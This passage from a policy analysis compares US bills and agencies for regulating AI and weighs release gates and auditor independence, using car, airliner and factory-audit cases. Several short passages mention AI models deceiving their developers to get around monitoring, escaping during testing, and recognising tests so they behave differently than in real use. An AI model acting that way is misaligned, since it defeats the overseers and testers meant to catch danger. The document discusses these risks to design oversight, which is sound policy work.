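| Commerce | Measurement and AI testing, with a small staff | Can publish its tests | Promotes AI exports | Export controls |
| Energy | National laboratories, supercomputers and nuclear weapons | Does both open and classified work | Develops AI for science | Appliance certificates and nuclear contractors |
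| Homeland Security | Cyber defense and infrastructure | Does both open and classified work | Uses face recognition itself | Some, including chemical plants until 2023 |
| Intelligence agencies | Hacking and foreign threats | Mostly classified | Use frontier models themselves | Very little over private firms |
| New agency | Must recruit it | Congress could decide | Could have no duty to promote AI | None at first |

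Commerce has the most relevant testing experience for the systems in S. 3312, especially face recognition, but its weakest point is independence. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* puts the department at the center of efforts to promote American AI abroad, and treats this as a reason to build a new laboratory within the department. That role is a conflict of interest for a regulator, because finding an American model unsafe could cost American companies sales.

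The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics persuaded Congress to break it up in 1974. A separate commission took over regulation, and the promotional work later went to the Department of Energy. Congress could make a similar split within Commerce by giving AI enforcement to an office with its own budget and no role in exports.

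The 2025 bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have put the Department of Energy in charge of the testing program. Developers of advanced AI would have to take part and could face fines of at least $1 million a day if they released a system without complying. The department's laboratories have some of the world's fastest computers and staff who can safely study whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, expertise that NIST could not easily copy.

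The Energy Department also has experience with product certification. Makers of refrigerators and other appliances test their products with the department's methods and certify that they meet its efficiency limits, and the department can fine makers that do not comply. S. 3312 proposes a similar method. But a refrigerator's electricity use is much easier to measure than an AI system's safety, and the department has little background in policing or biometrics. It also develops AI for its own research, often with the companies it would regulate.

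A July 2026 bill from Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch" and let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down or limit a model in emergencies such as a loss of control. CISA would write the detailed rules. Roll Call reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the switch and $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order. Ignoring an order for one day could cost a company about 67 times the basic $300,000 fine in S. 3312.

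CISA knows how attackers reach power grids and water systems, so it is a sensible choice for emergencies. It also inspected security at high-risk chemical plants until its authority to do so lapsed in 2023. But its legal powers apply mainly to federal agencies, and it often depends on companies to report attacks voluntarily, which raises the same concern about trust as at NIST. Its parent department, Homeland Security, is less suited to certifying biometric systems because its own officers use face recognition at airports and borders.

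Lieu's two bills together illustrate the case for dividing the work. He would have NIST study and measure AI without any enforcement power, and let Homeland Security act in an emergency. Neither bill provides for routine inspections, which would fall between those two roles.

The **intelligence agencies** understand what hostile governments could do with a frontier model, and the NSA already decides which models the June order covers. Secrecy helps when a test involves an unknown weakness in a military network, but it is a serious problem for certification. A company cannot run a classified test on its own product before it signs a certificate, and outside scientists cannot check whether the test works. The courts that decided the crash-test and truck-brake cases would probably not accept such a test as a fair basis for a fine.

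Independence is a problem here too. In May 2026 the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). A major customer has good reasons to want safe products, but it may also want them quickly and be reluctant to criticize a supplier it depends on.

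A new department or agency could avoid these conflicts because Congress could make safety its only duty, but it would take time to set up. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later with staff and powers from existing regulators. The Senate did not confirm its first director until 2013. A new AI agency would have fewer people to transfer and would compete with CAISI and AI companies for scarce experts. Being separate would not guarantee its independence, because the president would still choose its leaders and might be able to dismiss them.

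Commerce is the best of these choices for the uses that S. 3312 covered. Grid controllers and face recognition need public, repeatable tests, which are the kind of work NIST knows best, and most of that testing does not require classified information. The case for Commerce is weaker for frontier models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, because it would need the Energy laboratories or the NSA to run the classified tests and report the results. CAISI's mission already includes coordinating with both, and Cantwell and Rounds want to expand the laboratories' capacity to test models.

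If agencies share the work, each may expect another to act. A law should therefore name one Commerce official who must decide, within a fixed time, whether a system meets the standard, even when another agency ran the test. It should also fund the office before companies have to file certificates. If 300 utilities each filed one and each investigator could examine 10 a year, a team of six would need five years to examine them all once, and some of the controllers would have changed many times by then.

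## Should Commerce be able to stop a release?

S. 3312 would have barred the Secretary of Commerce from blocking a public release because of a company's risk report. Several later bills would let the department block a release. They differ in who tests the model, how dangerous it must be before it can be blocked, and what the developer may do while officials decide.

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water plants. Congress could choose one of three rules for its release:

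- Certify and release, as in S. 3312: The developer declares that the model meets the standard and puts it on sale. Commerce can act later if the declaration was false.
- Release unless the government objects: The developer gives notice, and Commerce has a fixed time to say no. If Commerce does not answer, the release goes ahead.
- No release without approval: The developer waits for Commerce to say yes. If Commerce does not answer, the model stays off the market.

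If Commerce had too few staff to review models in time, a rule that allows release unless Commerce objects would let dangerous models through, while a rule that requires its approval would delay safe ones.

### The forerunner: S. 5616

Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act (S. 5616) in December 2024 with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. The bill sets out a complete procedure for objecting to a release. It would create an AI Safety Review Office in Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national security experience. Eight other agencies, including the NSA and the Department of Energy, would each lend the office at least one employee for a year or more. The bill would authorize $50 million, five times what Congress gave CAISI for 2026.

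Within a year of enactment, the office would design a test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, the only risks for which it could require testing. The developer would run the test itself and send the results to Commerce with a written notice. The under secretary could then open a review, ask for more material, and prohibit the release if the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" risks of these kinds to national security.

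The under secretary would have to explain any prohibition. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The table shows the latest date for each step if Commerce accepted a notice on 1 March and the developer responded to each refusal the same day.

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Commerce finishes its review | 29 May |
| The developer learns the result | 3 June |
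| Commerce finishes a second review | 31 August |
| The developer learns the second result | 5 September |
| The Secretary decides an appeal | 4 December |

A developer that skipped the second review and appealed at once would have an answer by 1 September. But the 90 days for the first review start only when Commerce accepts the notice, and the bill sets no deadline for accepting it, so an official who wanted more time could keep calling the notice incomplete.

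Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model could face up to 10 years in prison. Commerce could also fine anyone who broke the act or its regulations up to $1 million a day, although the Supreme Court's *Jarkesy* ruling raises the same doubt about these fines as about those in S. 3312.

The bill prohibits deploying a model that Commerce has already rejected, but it does not expressly require a developer to wait during the review. Read literally, it would let a company send its notice on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. If the company had posted the model's weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download, a later prohibition would come too late. The Secretary could probably require a waiting period by regulation, because the bill allows rules on timing, but a future bill should state the period in the statute.

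S. 5616 is more careful about the harder question of how much danger the model itself adds. The office would first set a baseline for a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to any covered frontier model. It would then assess how far the new model raised that ability. A developer therefore couldn't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor had already released a similar one. But the baseline includes models below the bill's computing threshold, so as those models become more capable, the baseline rises and a new frontier model appears to add less danger.

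### Three bills from late 2026

Three House and Senate proposals from two years later would also put a new regulator in Commerce. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests | What must happen before release | How the government could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | The developer, using Commerce's test | Notice, and a review if Commerce wants one | Prohibition by the under secretary |
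| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organizations | The model does not have to meet a federal safety standard | Order against a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | The model must meet federal safety standards | Block by the Secretary, or an emergency order |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organizations | The developer must have approval | Refusal of approval |

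**The FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the 2026 bills. Hashim and colleagues write that Trahan's revised version has no binding federal safety standards. The binding rules in the July version were about procedure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for the safety frameworks that large developers must publish and follow. Each developer would choose its own thresholds for a dangerous capability. It would have to publish its framework and hire an auditor within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of becoming a large developer if that came later.

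The July text has one general test, which outside verifiers would apply to very large developers. Risk mitigation is "acceptable" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3 percent, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, so the result would depend largely on the verifier's judgment. Many people would also object to a 1 percent chance of such a disaster whatever the benefits, especially if they would not share in them.

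Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticized the earlier bill for letting a developer decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat. Trahan's revision at least partly answers that criticism by giving Commerce the power to block a release. But without a federal safety standard, a developer would struggle to predict when Commerce would use that power, and a court would have little basis for reviewing the decision.

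The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the proposals. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against third parties.

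The draft would also let CAISI regulate the pace of development. According to Hashim and colleagues, the center could require a company to set and obey limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which they interpret as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers are much broader than the power to stop a product, and they could affect a company long before it had anything to release.

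Most of these duties would begin 18 months after enactment, but the Secretary's emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately. According to the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, that power covers models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and the bill also provides for civil penalties and due process. For the first 18 months, Commerce could halt a dangerous model but could not enforce standards that might prevent the danger. Congress could shorten this gap by requiring developers to give notice and share existing test results from the start, since neither duty depends on a finished standard.

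Schiff's **MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system in which independent verification organizations do the tests. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them.

The Trump administration's reviews are voluntary, and its main leverage is the threat of export controls. A license would replace that uncertain threat with a legal duty for every covered release. Hashim and colleagues therefore overstate how much the government can require now when they describe licensing as in effect formalizing the current approach.

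How strict a licensing requirement would be depends on whether Commerce has a deadline and what happens if it misses it. If Commerce had to grant or refuse a license within 30 days, and approval were automatic after that, the requirement would work much like a rule that allowed a release unless Commerce objected. With no deadline, Commerce could keep a model off the market by never deciding, and so never have to defend a refusal.

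### How dangerous must the model be?

Even a strong power to block releases does little if the legal conditions for using it are too narrow. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and critics attack these conditions most. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), which summarizes Politico's account of the leaked text, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

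The word "imminent" could defeat the purpose of letting Commerce stop a release. Tests might show that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus in about a year, when no one is known to be trying. The risk is serious and foreseeable, but the developer's lawyers would argue that it isn't imminent, and they might win. Commerce would then have to wait for evidence of an attacker, who by that time would already have had the model's help.

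The draft also limits the sources of the risk to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. S. 5616 and the July FRONTIER text cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too.

Under Anthropic's draft, independent evaluators registered with Commerce would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. An evaluator that found such a risk in the first week of a two-month assessment could apparently stay silent for the other seven weeks. Starting the 72 hours when the evaluator discovers the risk would fix this.

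In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. An Anthropic spokesperson called the company's proposals "sensible policies". Narrow grounds for stopping a release protect companies from arbitrary orders, but Anthropic would be one of the main beneficiaries. A better rule would let Commerce stop a release that would substantially increase the chance of a catastrophe, however long the harm took to arrive, and would require "imminent" harm only for emergency orders that take effect before a hearing.

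### The Senate talks

In September, Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar tried to agree on a bill with a similar power. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce it as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that they disagreed over how far it should go.

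The senators had not published the bill's text, so these terms come from aides and a lobbyist. The bill would create a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable precautions. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". *美参议院酝酿AI监管立法* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of Reuters' reporting, adds that the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof and send government reviewers to test products. It was still unclear which precautions would count as reasonable.

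Under the bill described in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the work was aimed at catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. That list is shorter than the one in S. 5616 and would leave out a model that can attack water plants.

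If a Commerce order to stop a release takes effect at once and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market during the case. If Commerce must first persuade a judge, the model may be on sale until the judge rules. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting Commerce impose a short hold, perhaps 30 days, and requiring a court order to extend it. The hold would give the public some protection when the government had a strong case, and would cost the company at most a month of sales when the case was weak.

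By the end of September the talks had stalled, partly because Thune feared that rulemaking would give Commerce too much power. But officials have more discretion if they can block a release without published rules, because neither they nor the company has a set standard to follow. Anyone worried about an overbearing Commerce Department has good reason to want its criteria written down in advance, either by Congress or in a rule that courts can review.

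Cruz also blocked a bill that would have given the government access to models for 45 days before release. That is longer than the 30 days in the White House's voluntary process but half as long as a review under S. 5616.

Cantwell's October framework keeps rulemaking on the agenda for the next Congress. On the day she published it, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Lawsuits could supplement a power to block releases, and they don't require government testers. But they work poorly for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns.

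Trump could also veto any of these bills. He said in mid-September that the government already had enough power over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign new AI rules.

### The argument for a power to block

The case for stopping a release in advance depends on three premises all being true, and each is more convincing for some models than for others.

#### Some harms cannot be undone

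A company can switch off a model that it runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June when Commerce restricted two of its models. But it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, or a virus that someone has released. The government can wait for evidence before acting if a harm is reversible, but waiting for evidence of an irreversible harm means accepting the first disaster.

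The case for reviewing a model before release depends heavily on whether anyone could limit the damage afterward. Suppose a three-month review costs the public $1.5 billion by delaying a better model, and catches half of the dangerous models. If an irreversible disaster would cost $500 billion, the review is worthwhile when the chance of that disaster is above 0.6 percent, because half of 0.6 percent of $500 billion is $1.5 billion. If the company could limit the damage to $5 billion by switching the model off, the chance would have to exceed 60 percent. These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores safe models that a review would block by mistake, but the conclusion holds despite both limitations.

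#### Tests can reveal the danger beforehand

Tests are better at showing that a model can do something dangerous than at showing that it can't. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a water plant's network gives the regulator evidence that it has that ability. A failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because the testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts, or the model may have recognized the test.

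An objection rule is better than an approval rule because danger is easier to demonstrate than safety. Commerce needs only one convincing demonstration of danger to justify a prohibition. An approval rule requires the developer to provide evidence of safety, which current methods can rarely produce for a general model. A strict official could therefore refuse almost every model, while a lenient one would approve models after tests that proved little.

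Testers can measure danger against the baseline in S. 5616, but only imprecisely. They could give 100 novices ordinary internet access and another 100 both internet access and the new model, then count how many in each group complete a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon. If 5 succeed without the model and 15 with it, the best estimate is that the model adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. An office with a 90-day deadline would have trouble running a much larger trial, so Congress should expect decisions based on incomplete evidence and allow the office to revisit them.

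#### Competing firms will not wait

A developer that delays a release because it found a weakness in its model bears the whole cost of the delay, while most of the benefit goes to other people. If it waits three months and its rival does not, it loses customers, and the public may face the same danger from the rival's model. A rule that applies to both removes the competitive disadvantage of waiting.

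More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement in July called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The statement is good evidence that people who know the industry well don't expect the competition to slow down by itself. It doesn't show that they want Commerce to approve each release, and leaders of established companies may also see advantages in slowing their rivals.

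Companies do sometimes delay a release. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for about nine months because it feared misuse, but it had few close competitors then and much less revenue at stake. The premise holds even if only one company might rush, because a single irreversible release is enough to cause the harm.

### Objections and replies

#### Delay

The Institute for Security and Technology says a release gate binds "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". The rule would not have real force until the center could keep up with every frontier release.

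Half of the center's 2026 budget would pay for about 16 experts. If each review took four of them six weeks, they could finish about 35 a year. Five developers that each released four models a year would submit only 20, so the experts could keep up. But if each developer had to submit a new model or an update every month, the total would be 60, and about 25 would still be unreviewed after a year. Those releases would be on hold under an approval rule but already out under an objection rule.

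The definition of a new release therefore matters as much as the budget. Commerce could limit reviews to changes that might add a dangerous capability, such as further large-scale training or new tools, and let developers release security fixes immediately. It could also start each review before the model is finished, so that most of the review overlaps with the developer's own testing.

A deadline protects developers only if there are consequences when Commerce misses it. But automatic release could expose the public to a dangerous model. As a compromise, the under secretary could extend a review once, in writing, after finding specific evidence of danger. A lack of staff would not justify an extension.

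#### Political misuse

An administration with the power to stop releases could use it to punish a company that had criticized the president, help a friendly competitor, or object to a chatbot's answers about politics. It might never have to formally refuse a release, because a delay of a few months could hurt the company enough to make it cooperate.

S. 5616 contains some useful protections. It limits reviews to five kinds of risk, requires common rubrics for judging the results, and makes the under secretary explain any prohibition. Its appeal process is much weaker, because appeals go to the Secretary of Commerce, who is the under secretary's superior and serves the same president. A company whose release is blocked could probably sue under general administrative law, but a future bill should provide a fast appeal to a court, where judges can examine secret evidence in private.

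Approval rules may also face a constitutional challenge. American courts are very suspicious of laws that require a license before publication, and a developer could argue that releasing a model's weights is a form of speech. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel struck down licensing rules for the export of encryption source code on this ground, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The same reasoning may not extend to model weights, because nobody reads billions of numbers to exchange ideas, as programmers do with source code. A narrow power to stop a release when a danger has been demonstrated would be easier to defend than a license requirement for every advanced model.

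None of these protections would fully constrain a determined White House. But the June export controls show that officials can already take a model off the market under a law that was not written for AI safety. The realistic alternative to a power with written limits is therefore an improvised one, and the written limits would be an improvement only if Congress also restricted this use of export controls.

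#### Advantages for incumbents and foreign rivals

A $5 million evaluation is a minor expense for a company that spends $10 billion on AI but a serious one for a company that spends $100 million. Large firms also have lawyers who know the officials.

Restricting the rule to the most capable models answers much of this objection. In the earlier example, the chips for a training run at the threshold of S. 5616 would cost about $139 million, so the evaluation would add less than 4 percent to that cost. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who cosponsored Obernolte's original FRONTIER Act, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This answer becomes less convincing as training gets cheaper and smaller companies reach dangerous capabilities. The government could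 then run their tests at public expense, since the public receives most of the benefit.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. If American developers were nine months ahead of their foreign rivals, a three-month review would use up a third of their lead in released products. S. 5616 would cover foreign models that people in the United States can use, but Commerce could do little to punish a developer with no staff or property in the country. It could stop American companies from hosting or selling the model, but customers elsewhere could still choose a foreign product while they waited for the American one.

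Supporters can reply that a developer may keep improving its model and using it in its own research while Commerce reviews the release, so the company would lose sales rather than technical progress. This reply works for bills that regulate only release, but the SAFE AI draft would also cover internal use. Its supporters have to argue instead that the added safety is worth some loss of speed or that other countries will accept similar limits.

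#### Open models

Researchers and small companies value open models because these can be studied, adapted and run without depending on a large developer. An approval rule could end open releases of frontier models, since developers can't promise to control what strangers do with the weights.

S. 5616 counts an open-source release as deployment and anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A graduate student who adapted an open frontier model and posted the result might therefore have to run the government's full test and notify Commerce, even if the original developer had already done so. Exempting small modifications would spare the student, but a small modification could also remove a model's safeguards. So before an open model's first release, Commerce would have to test it with the kinds of changes a hostile user might make.

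Publishing weights is also the clearest case for requiring approval, because the developer can't withdraw them afterward. Congress could let a developer release a model that stays on its own servers unless Commerce objected within a fixed time, since the developer can still withdraw it. A developer would need approval to publish the weights of a model with a measured dangerous capability. It could publish other models' weights after only notifying Commerce, which would cover most of what researchers use. These rules would reduce the risk from American models, but water plants would still need protection against dangerous weights that foreign developers publish.

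#### Use inside the company

A rule about release does not prevent harm that a model does before it is released. S. 5616 defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so a developer could still use a model that Commerce had prohibited to write its software and run its experiments. A model could also escape during testing, before Commerce reviewed it. A strict rule might increase these risks, because companies would wait longer to release their most capable models and keep them in internal use.

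The July FRONTIER text goes a little further. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally, as well as whether to release it. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control. It also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Both can occur before release. But the developer would still decide for itself whether to use the model internally, under thresholds it had chosen.

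Whitesides and his colleagues have proposed the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, under which CAISI would track how far AI systems can research and develop their successors. The government would gain information about internal use but no power to stop it. The SAFE AI draft would add that power by requiring tests before internal deployment.

Internal use rarely has a launch date, however. Engineers start giving a model tasks while it is still in training, and its access to the company's systems may grow week by week. Commerce could require a test before a model first received certain permissions, such as changing the company's security software or running experiments without a person's approval. Evaluators stationed inside the company could check each of these permissions as it was granted, which a single review before release could not do. They would need the authority to order a temporary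 halt, because a model with those permissions could do serious damage while they waited 90 days for an answer from Washington.

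## Who should run the tests?

A tester needs access to the AI system, the skill to interpret the results, and the freedom to report a failure. The company that built the system usually has the most access and skill but the least freedom. S. 3312 would have relied on the company to certify its own system, while the 2026 bills would rely on private verifiers or government evaluators. The table compares the three kinds of tester.

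| | Company | Outside auditor | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Full | Depends on the contract or the law | Depends on the law |
| Expertise | Knows its own product best | Varies, and few know frontier models | Strongest on weapons |
| Independence | Lowest | Depends on who chooses and pays | No client, but open to political pressure |
| Speed | Can test while it builds | Weeks or months | Months if staff are short |
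| Cost | The company pays | The company or a shared fund pays | Taxpayers pay, unless the law sets fees |

Other industries have tried versions of all three, and their records show which weaknesses a law can repair.

### Cars: the maker certifies and the government checks

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA, the car safety agency, checks some of them afterward. The agency buys new cars from dealers, so the maker can't prepare a special car for the government, and it doesn't know which models the agency will choose. Laboratories then run the published tests on these cars. If a car fails, NHTSA investigates and can order a recall, which requires the maker to notify owners and repair the fault for free.

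In 2024, makers of vehicles and equipment issued more than 1,000 recalls covering about 35 million vehicles and other items. Ford alone issued about 150 in 2025, roughly double the previous one-year record for any carmaker. Most recalls concern defects that the federal standards don't cover, and companies start most recalls without being ordered to because the law punishes hiding a known defect. The system finds many faults, but it finds them after people have started driving the cars.

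Its worst failure involved airbags from the Japanese supplier Takata. The propellant in Takata's inflators could decay in heat and humidity, then explode and throw metal fragments at the driver. Honda issued its first recall for the fault in 2008, but Takata did not agree to a nationwide recall until 2015. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. The fault has killed at least 28 people in the United States, and the recalls cover about 67 million inflators.

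NHTSA's crash tests could not have revealed the fault, because they use new cars and the propellant took years to decay. The carmakers had also relied on a supplier's data without checking it well enough. A utility that certifies a grid controller built on another firm's model would depend on its supplier in the same way.

### What AI lacks

Commerce could not copy NHTSA's method of buying samples from dealers for most critical-impact systems. Vendors adapt a grid controller to each utility, for example, so dealers don't stock them. Commerce could open an ordinary customer account with an AI developer, but the developer might change the model the next day or notice which account belongs to the government. Congress could solve much of this problem by requiring each company to keep a sealed copy of the version it certified and give it to Commerce on request. Commerce can already download any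 model whose weights are public.

Spot checks also need a settled test, so that a failure in the government's laboratory is evidence against the company's certificate. Face recognition is close to having such a test, but general models are not.

Regulators also learn about car failures more easily than AI failures. A crash leads to a police report, an insurance claim and perhaps a complaint to NHTSA, so the agency hears about faults that its tests missed. Someone the police stop because of a false match may never learn that software was involved, so Commerce would depend more on company logs and whistleblowers. AI is easier to repair, at least when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can fix it for every customer at once, whereas many car owners never take a recalled vehicle to the dealer.

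Even with a good sample and an agreed method, a test can mislead if the product behaves differently while being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators in the United States and Europe had approved the cars before they went on sale, so government approval did not prevent the fraud. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Since language models can often distinguish a test from real use, their testers should also examine records of real use.

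### Airliners: company employees act for the regulator

The FAA, the federal aviation regulator, must approve an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, but it has too few engineers to check every part. Federal law lets it delegate some of this work. Since 2009 Boeing has run a unit of its own employees who decide, on the FAA's behalf, whether parts of a Boeing design meet the rules. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and fewer than 50 FAA staff oversaw it.

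The MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched too steeply. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing had changed MCAS so it could move the plane's horizontal stabilizer about four times as far as in the original design. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of this change but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it. In September 2020, the Democratic majority of the House Transportation Committee blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers,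 secrecy by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Its report cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the unit members who responded reported perceiving undue pressure.

The inquiries did not agree that delegation itself was the mistake. An expert committee appointed by the Transportation Department concluded in January 2020 that the system was sound and recommended improvements. The FAA would need many more engineers to do all the work itself, and would have trouble matching Boeing's knowledge of its own aircraft.

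Congress took a similar view in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, which kept delegation but changed its terms:

- The FAA must approve each new member of a company's unit and assign its own advisers to the members.
- Managers who interfere with a member's work can face fines.
- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command.
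- The FAA must check the main assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on critical features.

The changes have not fully removed the pressure. In 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that members of Boeing's reorganized unit could still face retaliation. The FAA had also taken back responsibility for issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work, with the company and the agency issuing certificates in alternate weeks so the FAA can directly compare its inspections with Boeing's.

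The FAA had decades of experience and detailed design rules, and it still missed a major change to one piece of software. Commerce has neither for frontier models, so an AI law that made developers' employees act for Commerce would start from a weaker position. If Congress delegates any of the testing, it should at least require developers to report every change that makes a system more powerful after its test, and leave the work on new kinds of danger to Commerce.

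### Factories: who pays the auditor?

Outside auditors may also have a conflict of interest, as Boeing did, because the company that hires them can replace them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat. State rules required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since an audit firm could work for the same plant for only three years in a row and could lose its license for a false report.

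The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned about half to a new system, while the others kept hiring their own auditors.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | 24,000 rupees (about $480) | 45,000 rupees (about $900) |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
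| Reward for accuracy | None | Higher pay for the more accurate auditors, in the second year |

The usual fee was less than the cost of taking all the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them. Under the usual system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, many of them just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest firms.

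Pollution from the plants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile for pollution. The dirtiest plants made the largest reductions, probably because Gujarat's regulator reserves its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest audits would have reduced pollution less if the regulator had ignored them.

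The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, a higher fee alone would not stop a plant from bribing its auditor, and repeat readings would do little if lenient auditors still won the most business. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

### Choosing and paying AI auditors

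The Gujarat results are a good reason not to let an AI company choose its auditor and negotiate the fee. The White House accord allows both, since each company that signed it will hire its own auditor by the end of December. A certification law could instead have Commerce assign auditors from an approved list, with companies paying a fixed fee into a common fund. If 300 utilities each paid $50,000 a year, the fund would collect $15 million a year, enough to audit every controller at $40,000 each and recheck 60 of them at $50,000 each.

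Rechecks should work well for grid controllers, because Commerce could run the same simulation on the same version of the software. They are less of a deterrent when an auditor does only a few audits. If Commerce rechecks a random 20 percent of reports, an auditor that falsifies ten has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8^10). An auditor that falsifies two has a 36 percent chance. Because there are few frontier developers to audit, Commerce should recheck part of every audit of them.

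Random assignment also needs a large enough pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all doing routine work. Few organizations can assess a frontier model, and some already advise the developers or build tests for them. Until there are more such organizations, Commerce might have to choose auditors by hand and publish its reasons.

Congress chose a milder reform for financial auditing after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Public companies still hire and pay their auditors, but a separate oversight board, created in 2002, decides who may audit them and can investigate and fine the auditors. A similar board would be easier to introduce for AI because companies would still choose their auditors. But Gujarat also licensed its auditors and could punish them, and the false reports continued until the researchers changed who chose and paid the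 auditors.

### The VET AI Act's tests of independence

The most detailed congressional attempt to define an AI auditor is the VET AI Act, which Hickenlooper reintroduced in July 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *S. 2615* (2025), an outside evaluator would have to meet four conditions:

1. It has no common ownership or corporate control with the developer or deployer.
2. It can demonstrate financial independence from them.
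3. It employs nobody whom they also employ.
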